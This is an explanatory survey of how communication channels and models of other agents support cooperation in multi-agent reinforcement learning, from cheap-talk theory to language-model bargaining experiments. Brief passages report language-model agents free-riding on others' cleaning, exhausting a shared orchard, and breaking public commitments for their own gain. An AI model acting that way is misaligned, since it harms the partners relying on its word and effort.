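# Communication and models of other agents as sources of cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how to measure them

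## Learning agents with partly conflicting interests

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and reward. It observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number as its reward, and over many repetitions it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way at the same time in a shared environment, so each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, sort these environments by their rewards. Agents in a cooperative environment all receive the same reward, while in a competitive environment their rewards sum to zero. In a mixed-motive environment, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

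Cooperation is hardest to explain in mixed-motive settings, because an agent can often do well by leaving the work to others. When agents learn to cooperate anyway, researchers often credit either a channel for sending each other messages or each agent's model of the others.

### The game in symbols

The usual formal description is the partially observable Markov game, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, set out for any number of players. The game has n agents and a set of states, where a state s is a complete description of the world at one moment. No agent sees s. Agent i receives a private observation oᵢ = O(s, i), which in their grid games is a window of 15 by 15 cells around the agent. It draws an action aᵢ from its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), a rule that gives each available action a probability. The state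 and all n actions together fix the probabilities of the next state, T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), and one reward per agent, rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). Agent i learns to maximise its own long-run total,

Vᵢ = E[ rᵢ(step 0) + γ·rᵢ(step 1) + γ²·rᵢ(step 2) + … ],

where E is the average over chance events and γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count for slightly less.

Agents with private observations have something to tell each other. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through a case with two rescuers and a victim behind one of two doors. Each rescuer gets a signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time. A rescuer with one "left" signal should put the chance of the left door at 0.8, or at 0.94 if it knew that its partner had also received "left". A message from the partner could provide that information. The rescuers share one reward, so neither has anything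 to gain by lying, but agents in a mixed-motive game may.

### Independent and centralised training

The simplest way to train several agents is to run an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm in each. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues did this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), where each agent treated the other as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán states exactly when this is sound. If all the other agents keep their policies fixed, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and solving it gives the best response to the others. When all the agents learn at once, the problem changes while each agent is solving it, and the usual convergence guarantees no longer hold.

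Independent learners can therefore end up with poor results even when their interests coincide. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents share a reward and each picks one of three actions. If they both pick the first, second or third action, the reward is 10, 6 or 4 respectively. If one picks the first and the other the second, the reward is −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. While the partner is still choosing at random, the three actions yield average rewards of −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so both agents come to prefer the third and receive 4 instead of 10. Since the agents' interests never conflict in this game, it shows that a poor group result is not in itself evidence of selfishness.

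Centralised training gives the learning algorithm information that the agents will lack later. In the most common arrangement each agent still acts on its own observation, aᵢ ~ πᵢ(· | oᵢ), but during training a second network, the critic, judges the situation from the full state and everyone's actions, Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). The critic then drops out when the agents are put to use, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) casts the net wider and includes anything unavailable at run time, such as the other agents' policies or a common set of network parameters. (Control can also stay central at run time, but *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that the joint action space then grows exponentially. Five agents with eight actions each already have 32,768 joint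 actions.)

The training setup matters for explaining where a behaviour came from. Two agents that run the same network each have, in effect, a copy of the other, so it is much less surprising if they understand each other's messages than if agents that learned separately do. Centralised information and a common reward are also different things, though papers often change both together.

### One dilemma, in a table and over time

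A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each cell gives the payoff of player 1 and then of player 2, with the numbers that Leibo and colleagues use:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
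| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Write R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1), S for cooperating with a defector (0) and T for defecting against a cooperator (4). Leibo and colleagues call a game with payoffs of this form a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R (greed) and P > S (fear) also holds. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. Stag Hunt has only fear, because nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, but a player who cooperates with a defector gets less than under mutual defection. Whether a promise is worth anything depends a good deal on which of these two motives is present.

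In a table like this, cooperation is a single action. Outside such tables, people cooperate through a series of actions over time, and to varying degrees. Leibo and colleagues proposed the sequential social dilemma to capture this. It is a Markov game with many steps in which cooperation and defection are properties of policies, and the long-run payoffs of those policies satisfy the same inequalities. Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to n players. Let R_c(k) and R_d(k) be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when k agents cooperate. Mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than mutual defection, R_c(n) > R_d(0), and a higher payoff than being the exploited cooperator, R_c(n) > R_c(0). Defection must also give a higher payoff than cooperation when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed).

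Researchers estimate these payoffs because nobody can derive them by hand for a game with thousands of states. Hughes and colleagues forced agents to act as cooperators or defectors, for instance by removing some agents' ability to clean, and then measured the reward each type received in different mixtures of the two.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Two grid games carry much of the evidence. In both, agents walk about a two-dimensional map and earn 1 for each apple they collect.

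In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river, and the more there is, the fewer apples grow. Above a certain level, none grow. In the five-agent version by Hughes and colleagues, each episode starts just past that level, so no agent earns anything until one leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning earns no direct reward. Once a few agents are cleaning, the others do better by staying among the apples, which is greed in the sense above.

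In Harvest nobody needs to do any work. An empty spot regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two steps of it, and if none remain, it never regrows. The cooperative policy is to leave some. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a faster re-implementation of these and other games, use lower probabilities than Hughes and colleagues did:

| Apples left nearby | Hughes and colleagues: chance of regrowth per step | Average wait | SocialJax: chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
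|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.025 | 40 steps |

An episode in the Hughes version lasts 1,000 steps, so a thinned-out patch is nearly as bad as a dead one. Scores from different versions of "Harvest" are not comparable, and it is not always obvious which version a paper uses. Guo and colleagues also found that in the open-map version one defector is enough to hurt everyone badly, because it takes the last apple of a patch.

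Both games usually include a beam that agents can fire at each other, and its effect also varies. In the Hughes version, the shooter loses 1 unit of reward and the target loses 50. In other versions, the beam temporarily removes the target from the game. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work with the removal beam in which self-interested learners first explored, then stripped the field bare, and finally learned to remove rivals so that the few who remained could live off the regrowth. Apples can therefore last in these versions without any agent learning restraint.

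Self-interested learners do badly at both games. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, agents trained on individual rewards earned a mean return of 0 in Cleanup. When the rewards were changed so that an apple picked by another agent counted half as much as one's own, the return rose to 1,780. A fully common reward gave only 970, probably because agents could no longer tell which of their own actions had helped. So agents can cooperate in Cleanup without messages or a special mechanism for modelling others, and any claim that either one helps should be compared with this result.

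Researchers still use these games, now with language models as the players. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had teams of five play versions with hidden rules over five trials of up to 400 steps. The agents could keep notes between trials but could not talk. In most teams, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". In the Harvest version, every team exhausted the orchard. In a team of five different models, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after two of the others had almost stopped, and it earned far less than it had among copies of itself.

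### Channels, and how much a message tells

A communication channel gives agents a second kind of action. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) adds such a channel to the games Cleanup and Harvest. At each step, every agent makes a move and also picks one symbol from a small vocabulary. All agents see the combined list of symbols at the next step. The symbols have no preset meaning. Game theorists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because sending a symbol carries no penalty and changes nothing on the map, so it can affect rewards only through how listeners react.

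Researchers need a measure of how closely messages go with behaviour, and the usual one is mutual information. It tells how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Suppose a sender uses two symbols, A and B, equally often, and a listener then either cleans or harvests, with these joint probabilities:

| | Listener cleans | Listener harvests |
|---|---|---|
| Sender emits A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
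| Sender emits B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The formula is I(M; A) = Σ p(m, a) · log₂[ p(m, a) / (p(m)·p(a)) ], summed over all four cells. Each symbol and each action has probability 0.5, so if messages and actions were unrelated, every cell would be 0.25 and the sum would be 0 bits. Here the sum is 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4), or about 0.28 bits. If the listener had always cleaned after A and always harvested after B, the sum would be 1 bit, the most that two equally likely symbols can carry.

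The 0.28 bits do not show that the messages affected the listener. If both agents can see the river, and the sender tends to send A when it is dirty while the listener tends to clean when it is dirty, the table could look exactly the same without the channel. Jaques and colleagues also note that mutual information is symmetric between two agents, whereas they wanted to reward the effect of one on the other.

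### Theory of mind, and who put the behaviour there

Theory of mind means representing what another agent believes, wants, intends or is able to do, and using that to predict it. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) argues that in multi-agent reinforcement learning the term often means only predicting the other agent's next action, and that prediction alone is too weak a test. In its experiments, language models played a hundred rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. When asked, the 70-billion-parameter LLAMA-2 model predicted that move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had played the best reply to each prediction, it would have scored about 0.05 points per round less than perfect play. It actually scored 0.97 less, about the same as random play. The paper calls the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability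 to adapt to them functional theory of mind. That distinction still applies, though these are old models and the result may not hold for current ones.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning cannot state their predictions in words, so researchers examine their internal activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations to test what information can be read from them. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used such probes to read how fast a partner worked from the memory of agents in a cooking game. This shows that the memory contained the information, but not whether the agents used it.

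Behaviour "emerges", to use the word in that title, when it arises in learning or interaction without anyone having directly programmed, rewarded, prompted or copied it. It is scripted when code, rules, prompts, a human operator or memorised examples fixed it in advance. It is fair to call the behaviour of Mon-Williams and colleagues' agents emergent, since the agents received only the task reward and had no component or extra objective for modelling partners. Guo and colleagues used a clearly scripted baseline, the hand-written OpenSocialJax policy that eats every apple as soon as it can.

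Much of the cooperation that researchers report comes partly from the agents and partly from their designers. When Hughes and colleagues penalised agents for earning more than the others, groups of five came to have two members who regularly cleaned the river. The researchers chose the penalty, but they didn't program the cleaning or decide which agents would do it. In OpenSocialJax, software gave the language models a written record at every step of what the other agents had been doing, so part of any "partner model" in their notes was supplied to them. Cooperation can also come from human operators. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examines a platform where all the participants are AI agents, and argues that without a way to separate out human influence, nobody can tell whether the communities there were social organisation among the agents or the work of people running bots.

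A report that agents cooperated because they could talk, or because they modelled one another, therefore leaves three questions open. The first is whether the messages carry information, or whether the network represents anything about its partner. The second is whether the communication or modelling causes the cooperation, since a change of reward can produce cooperation on its own. The third is which measurement would come out differently if the agents were ignoring the messages, or if the apparent understanding had come from the programmer, the prompt or the training data.

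## When self-interested agents have reason to communicate

A promise to cooperate is nearly worthless in the Prisoner's Dilemma and can be quite useful in Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays more whether or not a player believes the promise, so talking beforehand should change nothing. In Stag Hunt it can change a good deal. Take payoffs of 4 each for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. A player who believes the promise does best by cooperating too, and its partner then does best by keeping the promise. (The promise still proves nothing. A player who plans to defect also wants its partner to cooperate, since that is worth 3 to it and not 1, so it would promise the same thing.)

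Long before anyone trained neural networks to send messages that don't directly affect payoffs, game theorists had worked out how much such messages can convey. Their results explain much of what trained agents later did and failed to do.

### Babbling

In the simplest case, the agents' interests do not conflict. In an example by Garrido-Merchán, a sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, which are equally likely, and a receiver that cannot see the state has to name it. Both earn 1 if the receiver is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without messages, the receiver guesses, and both earn 0.5 on average. With two symbols, the sender can use one for A and the other for B, and both earn 1.

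Every cheap talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, however closely the players' interests agree. In this equilibrium, the sender picks its symbol at random and the receiver ignores it. It is an equilibrium because neither agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A random symbol gives the receiver no information to act on, and the sender's choice of symbol has no effect on a receiver that ignores it.

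Garrido-Merchán points out that a training run that ends with an unused channel may therefore have converged, but to an equilibrium the researchers did not want. A bigger channel would not help in that case. The useful code also has two versions, because the sender could equally well swap the two symbols, so two pairs of agents that learn separately may learn different codes and fail to communicate when the pairs mix.

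### How much a biased speaker can convey

When interests diverge, the useful equilibria get worse and then disappear. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a speaker who knows something that a listener needs to know, where the two want somewhat different things done about it. They showed that the speaker in effect divides the possible states into intervals and reports only which interval the true state is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself is correct.)

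In the standard worked case, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The speaker sees θ and sends a message, and the listener then picks a number y. The listener loses (y − θ)², so it wants y to match the state. The speaker loses (y − θ − b)², so it wants y to be higher than the state by an amount b, called the bias. For example, the speaker could be an expert who always wants slightly more spent on a project than the client does.

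Exact reporting is not stable here. Suppose b is 0.05 and the listener believes every report. A speaker that saw 0.40 would report 0.45 to get the action it prefers. The listener would learn to subtract 0.05, the speaker would exaggerate by more, and so on.

Coarse reports can survive, because a speaker that may only choose between "low" and "high" cannot exaggerate by a little. Suppose that the intervals have end points t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂, …, up to 1. On hearing that the state lies in an interval, the listener picks the interval's midpoint. A speaker whose state is exactly on the boundary t₁ must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, otherwise speakers near the boundary would switch. The action it would like best is t₁ + b, so this point has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

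t₁ + b = ½ · [ (t₀ + t₁)/2 + (t₁ + t₂)/2 ].

Rearranging gives (t₂ − t₁) = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b, so each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it. A speaker with an upward bias would like to make high claims anyway, so those claims have to be vaguer.

With b = 0.05, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. Three intervals of lengths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4 add up to 1 if w is about 0.133, so the cuts are at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the listener responds with about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. Four intervals would need w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) + (w + 0.6) = 1, which makes w negative, so the speaker can use at most three. In general, N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

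| Bias b | Most intervals the speaker can report | Cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | none needed |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | none |

At b = 0.05 the listener's average loss is 0.083 under babbling, 0.023 with two intervals and 0.016 with three, so even a coarse code reduces the loss a lot. The speaker's average loss is always the listener's plus b², so it is 0.018 with three intervals. If the speaker could commit to telling the exact truth, its loss would be only 0.0025. Both agents do worse because the speaker cannot credibly promise to be honest.

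A speaker who can commit will not always choose honesty, however. Garrido-Merchán works through a standard example from the theory of persuasion, in which a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Defendants are guilty 30% of the time. If the prosecutor commits to a perfectly accurate investigation, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. If the prosecutor instead commits to one that flags all guilty defendants and three in seven innocent ones, a flagged defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing how the investigation works.

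Garrido-Merchán calls the interval bound a hard limit that no architecture can exceed. That seems right for agents that meet once and have settled into an equilibrium. But agents that are still learning may not be in equilibrium, and agents that meet repeatedly are playing a different game, in which the listener can punish a liar later. The number 0.25 also depends on the particular losses in this example, so it can't be used as a threshold for Cleanup or for a negotiation. The general pattern does carry over, in that closer interests allow finer messages and babbling is always possible.

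### Learning a protocol when the reward is shared

The theory describes which codes would be stable, but not how agents could find one. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) proposed two methods for doing so, and much of the later work builds on them. All the tasks in the paper were fully cooperative, with one reward for the whole team.

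Learning to communicate is difficult because an agent that happens to send a useful symbol earns nothing extra unless the receiver happens to respond in the right way. If it doesn't, the sender learns to avoid that symbol. One of their tasks was a version of a well-known riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time and can communicate only by switching a light on or off. The team wins if a prisoner correctly announces that everyone has visited. With four prisoners and ten days, a single prisoner already has 4^88,572 possible policies, so random exploration will hardly ever find a set of policies that work together.

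In their first method, reinforced inter-agent learning, sending a message is another action. Each agent has a network that estimates the long-run reward of every available move and every available message, and it usually picks the move and the message with the highest estimates. It learns the estimates for both from the rewards that follow.

The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning, uses the fact that training can be centralised even if acting is not. Neural networks learn by computing how their error would change if each internal number were slightly different, and adjusting accordingly. During training, Foerster and colleagues connected the sender's output directly to the receiver's input, so that this calculation could continue backwards from the receiver into the sender. For this to work, a message has to be a real number m that can change smoothly. In training the receiver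 gets

m̂ = logistic(m + noise),

which squeezes the noisy number into the range between 0 and 1. When the agents are put to use, the receiver gets only a single bit, 1 if m > 0 and 0 otherwise. The noise pushes the sender towards very high or very low values of m, because middling values get lost, and so little changes when real numbers give way to bits.

A small example from the paper's appendix shows how feedback from the receiver helps the sender learn. The sender sees a bit s₁. The receiver sees another bit s₂ and chooses a bit a. Both earn +1 if s₁ + s₂ + a is even and −1 if it is odd, so the receiver needs to know s₁. Before the two share a code, each message is followed by +1 half the time and −1 half the time. The average reward is therefore 0 for both messages, and a sender that learns from reward alone gets no signal about which to send. But the receiver's error depends on its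 own bit and action as well as the message, so the correction passed back to the sender does not average to zero, and the sender can start to adjust its messages.

In the experiments with three prisoners, every method found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, with the light showing whether one or two prisoners had already been in the room. With four prisoners, agents trained by the reinforced method with separate networks did not beat a baseline without communication. The differentiable method with one network shared by all agents did best. In a harder task, each agent saw a handwritten digit and had to tell its partner which digit it was, one bit at a time over several steps. The reinforced method failed to learn this, while the differentiable method learned a binary code for the digits.

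Shared reward makes every helpful code stable, because anything that helps the receiver act better also raises the sender's reward. It also justifies the differentiable method, which adjusts the sender's messages to reduce the receiver's error. This is in the sender's interest only because the two agents have the same reward. If their rewards conflicted, the same procedure would train the sender to help the receiver even when this lowered the sender's own reward. If such agents then communicated honestly, their honesty would be due much more to the training algorithm than to their incentives.

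Both approaches spread quickly. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) lists ten methods that train messages by reinforcement, and in eight of them agents also learn whether to send a message. More recent differentiable methods rely on approximations that let the error signal pass through discrete symbols. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses differentiable inter-agent learning for agents that have to discover a channel before they can use it.

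### Selfish negotiators and an empty channel

Two years after Foerster and colleagues, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, asked whether agents with separate rewards would learn to communicate too. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has a private value, from 0 to 10, for a unit of each item. They take turns proposing a split or accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The number of turns is random, between 4 and 10, because with a fixed number the agent with the second-to-last turn waited until then to make a lopsided offer, which the other had to accept or get nothing.

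The agents have up to two channels. The proposal channel shows each agent the split that the other is proposing, and a proposal is binding if accepted. The linguistic channel is cheap talk, in which agents send strings of arbitrary symbols that aren't binding, so they are free to lie. When only the linguistic channel is open, the proposals still determine the split, but the agents can't see each other's proposals and have to accept or refuse based only on the symbols.

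Cao and colleagues trained selfish agents, each rewarded for its own items, and prosocial agents, both rewarded with the sum. No error signal passed from one agent to the other. The scores are the joint reward as a fraction of the best possible, averaged over 20 training runs:

| | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals | No channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
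| Prosocial agents | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The selfish agents did no better with the symbols than without communication. They mostly repeated a single symbol and randomly alternated in claiming every item. Binding proposals helped them, and they typically ended up with roughly equal shares.

The prosocial agents did use the symbols. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the agents' private values from the messages, where a blank transcript gives 20% accuracy. For the prosocial pairs, accuracy was 26% for the agent that moved first and 81% for the other, compared with 21% and 25% for the selfish pairs. So in the prosocial pairs, the second agent reported what it valued, and the first worked out a good split. Communication still increased reward only slightly, because prosocial agents without a channel already reached 0.95.

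Cao and colleagues took the result as evidence that cooperation is a precondition for language. They connected it to Crawford and Sobel's analysis, which they summarised as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. That is true of large divergences, but the theory allows coarse messages when the divergence is smaller. These two agents have substantial common interests, since they value the items differently and both get nothing without a deal, so the theory does not rule out communication between them even though they are selfish. Because babbling is also always an equilibrium, the experiment can't distinguish agents that had no reason to talk from agents that never found a way to.

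The agents had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a liar, and the paper conjectures that repeated play would make honest messages more worthwhile. It also cites earlier work in which communication helped agents to cooperate, but notes that its designers had written the speech acts in advance and hard-coded their consequences.

A final experiment placed one agent in a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial. Knowing its partner's identity consistently helped a selfish agent, which could pick out the prosocial agents and exploit them. Prosocial agents clearly beat the no-channel score of 0.95 in only one condition, with five prosocial partners and no name tags, where they used the symbols to reach 0.98. With name tags, they apparently relied on the names and ignored the messages, so a channel may go unused because something easier does the same job.

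### Degrees of conflict

For a few years, the negative result seemed to hold generally. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, reports that plain cheap talk had also failed among self-interested agents in sequential social dilemmas, which led researchers to try rewarding agents for influencing each other. Nearly all the positive results came from agents that shared a reward.

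Comparing fully selfish with fully prosocial agents is a rather blunt test, however. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) instead varies the degree of conflict between a sender and a receiver. Each has a target on a circle. Only the sender knows where the targets are, and the receiver chooses a point. The angle between the targets ranges from 0°, where interests coincide, to 180°, where they are opposed. The game is closely related to Crawford and Sobel's, with the angle in the role of the bias. Agents with standard learning algorithms and separate rewards learned to communicate when their interests partly conflicted. They communicated less as the angle grew, and from about 120° communication was negligible.

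So selfish agents can still learn a protocol, and the degree of conflict between them matters much as the theory predicts. Noukhovitch and colleagues also separated communication from manipulation, in which the sender changes the receiver's behaviour to its own advantage and leaves the receiver worse off than if it had heard nothing. A receiver that reacts to messages may be communicating or being manipulated, so it helps to look at both agents' rewards as well as whether the receiver listens.

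They then went back to the negotiation game and could not reproduce the linguistic-channel result. The agent with the upper hand learned to hide its proposal, presumably because showing it could only help the other side. After a small change to the rules, selfish agents did communicate. They argued that communication emerges only when both agents benefit from it. On that reading, the rules of the 2018 game contributed to the lack of communication, and Cao and colleagues' broader conclusion about cooperation and language was too strong. The results do not undermine the narrower claim in the 2024 survey *Emergent Language* that meaningful communication may emerge in cooperative settings but not in fully competitive or manipulative ones.

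Later work also studies what besides a common reward can keep cheap talk useful. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same non-binding, unverifiable channel as Cao and colleagues, but its sender has better information than the receiver and no actions of its own. This is a learning version of the prosecutor's problem, in which the sender can get what it wants only by choosing what to reveal.

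In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026), Song, Shen and colleagues simulated 2,500 players who may send a free signal before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating means giving up some payoff to give the other player a larger benefit. Talk should be useless in this game between two strangers, and some strategies signal cooperation and then defect. Players mostly copy more successful neighbours and occasionally switch to a random strategy. When each player interacted with only about four neighbours, cooperation survived in many runs, and on average it was highest when about one update in a thousand was a random switch. When everyone interacted with everyone, cooperation collapsed completely without random switching and rose only trivially with it. The signal therefore helped only where cooperators could form clusters and mostly meet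 each other.

### Language models at the bargaining table

By 2026 the agents in such experiments were often language models, which do not need to invent a code. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of them buy resources from a common pool. In each of a game's four rounds, the pool holds 10 units of one resource, 10 of another and 6 of a third. Each agent has a budget and three private projects, each of which needs a particular mix of resources and pays a reward every time the agent completes it. The agents send up to five messages each and then buy at the same time. If together they ask for more of any resource than the pool holds, the round is void and both get nothing.

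The amount of conflict is again adjustable. The researchers measured it by dividing the best joint reward by the sum of what each agent could earn if it had the pool to itself. At 1.0 both agents can earn their full individual rewards, and at 0.5 they can earn only half of that total between them. The researchers included only scenarios that every model could solve alone when given full information. They tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in all six possible pairings. Each pairing played ten games in each of twelve conditions, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds.

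A separate set of games without messages served as the baseline. It was smaller, with 32 rounds for each combination of model, conflict level and partner arrangement, and only copies of the same model played each other. The comparison is nonetheless like with like, since the published averages with talk also match the figures for pairs of copies. Efficiency is the joint reward as a share of the best possible:

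| Compatibility of goals | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk | Valid rounds without talk | Valid rounds with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

The gain is large at every level of conflict, and the last two columns show where it comes from. A void round scores zero, so dividing efficiency by the share of valid rounds gives the average efficiency of valid rounds. At the highest level of conflict, that is about 83% without talk and 91% with it. Most of the rise in overall efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2% therefore comes from the agents asking for the same units less often. A smaller part comes from better splits, with the agents reaching the joint optimum in 33.0% of rounds with talk, compared with 7.5% without it.

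This makes the result much less surprising in the light of cheap-talk theory. Suppose the pool holds 10 units of wood and one agent announces that it will take 6. If its partner believes this, the partner does best to ask for at most 4, and then the first agent does best to take its 6. The announcement is worth believing and worth keeping, much like the promise in Stag Hunt. Yao and colleagues call the 0.5 condition competitive, and the agents do compete over who gets more, but the rule about void rounds gives them a strong common interest in not colliding. (They cite a related experiment by Hachem Madmoun in which a one-word channel raised cooperation between language models in Stag Hunt from 0% to 48.3%.)

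### Where the talk breaks down

The study's title refers to the agents' remaining failures in grounding, the process by which people in a conversation make sure they understand each other well enough for their purpose. Yao and colleagues describe four ways in which the agents' grounding failed.

When one agent's memory was wiped after each round and it was told that it faced a new opponent, the share of optimal rounds fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, but rose slightly for Sonnet. Agents that did have a shared history sometimes stuck to poor choices. In 29.2% of the 339 valid but suboptimal rounds in unchanged scenarios, they repeated exactly the same purchases. Agents also asked for identical amounts of a resource in 12.5% of all rounds, and nearly half of those rounds were suboptimal because the agents' projects called for unequal shares.

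The fourth failure, in which agents agreed on a plan and then did something else, matters most for cheap talk. A language model that labelled the transcripts found a broken public commitment in 41.7% of the void rounds, against 7.4% of the optimal ones. (On 40 rounds that people also labelled, its agreement with them on this label was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.) In some of these cases, the agent that had proposed the plan started its private reasoning from scratch without mentioning the plan. In others, the agent switched once it noticed an option with a higher reward for itself. Yao and colleagues classify both as a failure to connect words to later actions. The second looks at least as much like ordinary defection, which a non-binding promise permits, and they list telling the two explanations apart as future work.

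In 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini, both agents could see each other's projects from the start, which tested whether missing information was the problem. Void rounds fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, and unhelpful equal splits nearly disappeared. But the share of optimal rounds did not improve (52.9% before, 50.0% after), broken commitments stayed at about 14% of rounds, and agents repeated poor purchases twice as often. So revealing private information, which is all that a message does in Crawford and Sobel's model, solved only part of the problem. In a small test of 20 games, a prompt that told agents to reason about the other side's goals lowered the share of optimal rounds from 20.7% to 16.3%.

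These failure rates may already be out of date because Yao and colleagues tested no flagship models, but the comparison with silence is more likely to hold up.

### Why these agents talk usefully

Cao and colleagues' selfish agents did not benefit from their symbols, while the language models, each instructed to maximise its own cumulative reward, benefited greatly from English. The most obvious difference is the language itself. Agents that start from random settings have to develop a code together, but the models had already learned from human text what sentences like "I'll take six wood" mean, so they avoid the hardest part of the problem that Foerster and colleagues described. The models also don't have to be copies of each other to be useful to each other. Under the strongest conflict, Sonnet paired with GPT-5 mini reached 79.8% efficiency, against 63.7% for two Sonnets and 68.2% for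 two GPT-5 minis.

The models also seem inclined to cooperate from the start. The transcript labels show agents volunteering information about their private projects in 55.7% of rounds, appealing to fairness in 17.4% and using threatening language in only 2.4%. The prompt in the main experiment did not ask for any of this. It did require agents to always say something, and its sample reply, included to illustrate the format, showed an agent planning to bluff. The inclination towards openness and even splits probably comes from the models' training, first on human text and then on how to behave as an assistant, and some of it may be memorised bargaining dialogue.

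Habit is hard to separate from sensible strategy in this game, though. An agent that hides its plans is likely to end up in a void round, so even a purely selfish agent would have reason to say what it intends to buy. The study did not measure how often agents lied about their projects, which would have been better evidence.

Repeated play, which Cao and colleagues thought might make honesty worthwhile, could also explain why talking helps, but it does not seem to be the main reason. At the highest level of conflict, agents with a stable partner averaged about 67% efficiency with talk and 17% without. When one agent's memory was wiped and it expected a new opponent every round, the averages were about 59% and 19%. Most of the benefit of talking remained, though this is not quite a test of strangers who meet once, because only one of the two agents forgot.

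That leaves the language, the cooperative habits and the void-round rule, none of which the experiment varied. Replacing English with arbitrary symbols would show how much the result depends on a language the models already share. Keeping English but using a game where a selfish speaker gains by misleading its listener, like the one with targets on a circle, would show how much it depends on their cooperative habits.

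## Whether messages change what the listener does

Most researchers who conclude that their agents communicate have shown that the agents get more reward with a communication channel than without one. That is enough evidence of communication in some games, such as referential games, where a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several others. Since the agents only send and interpret messages, a better score has to come from better messages or better interpretation.

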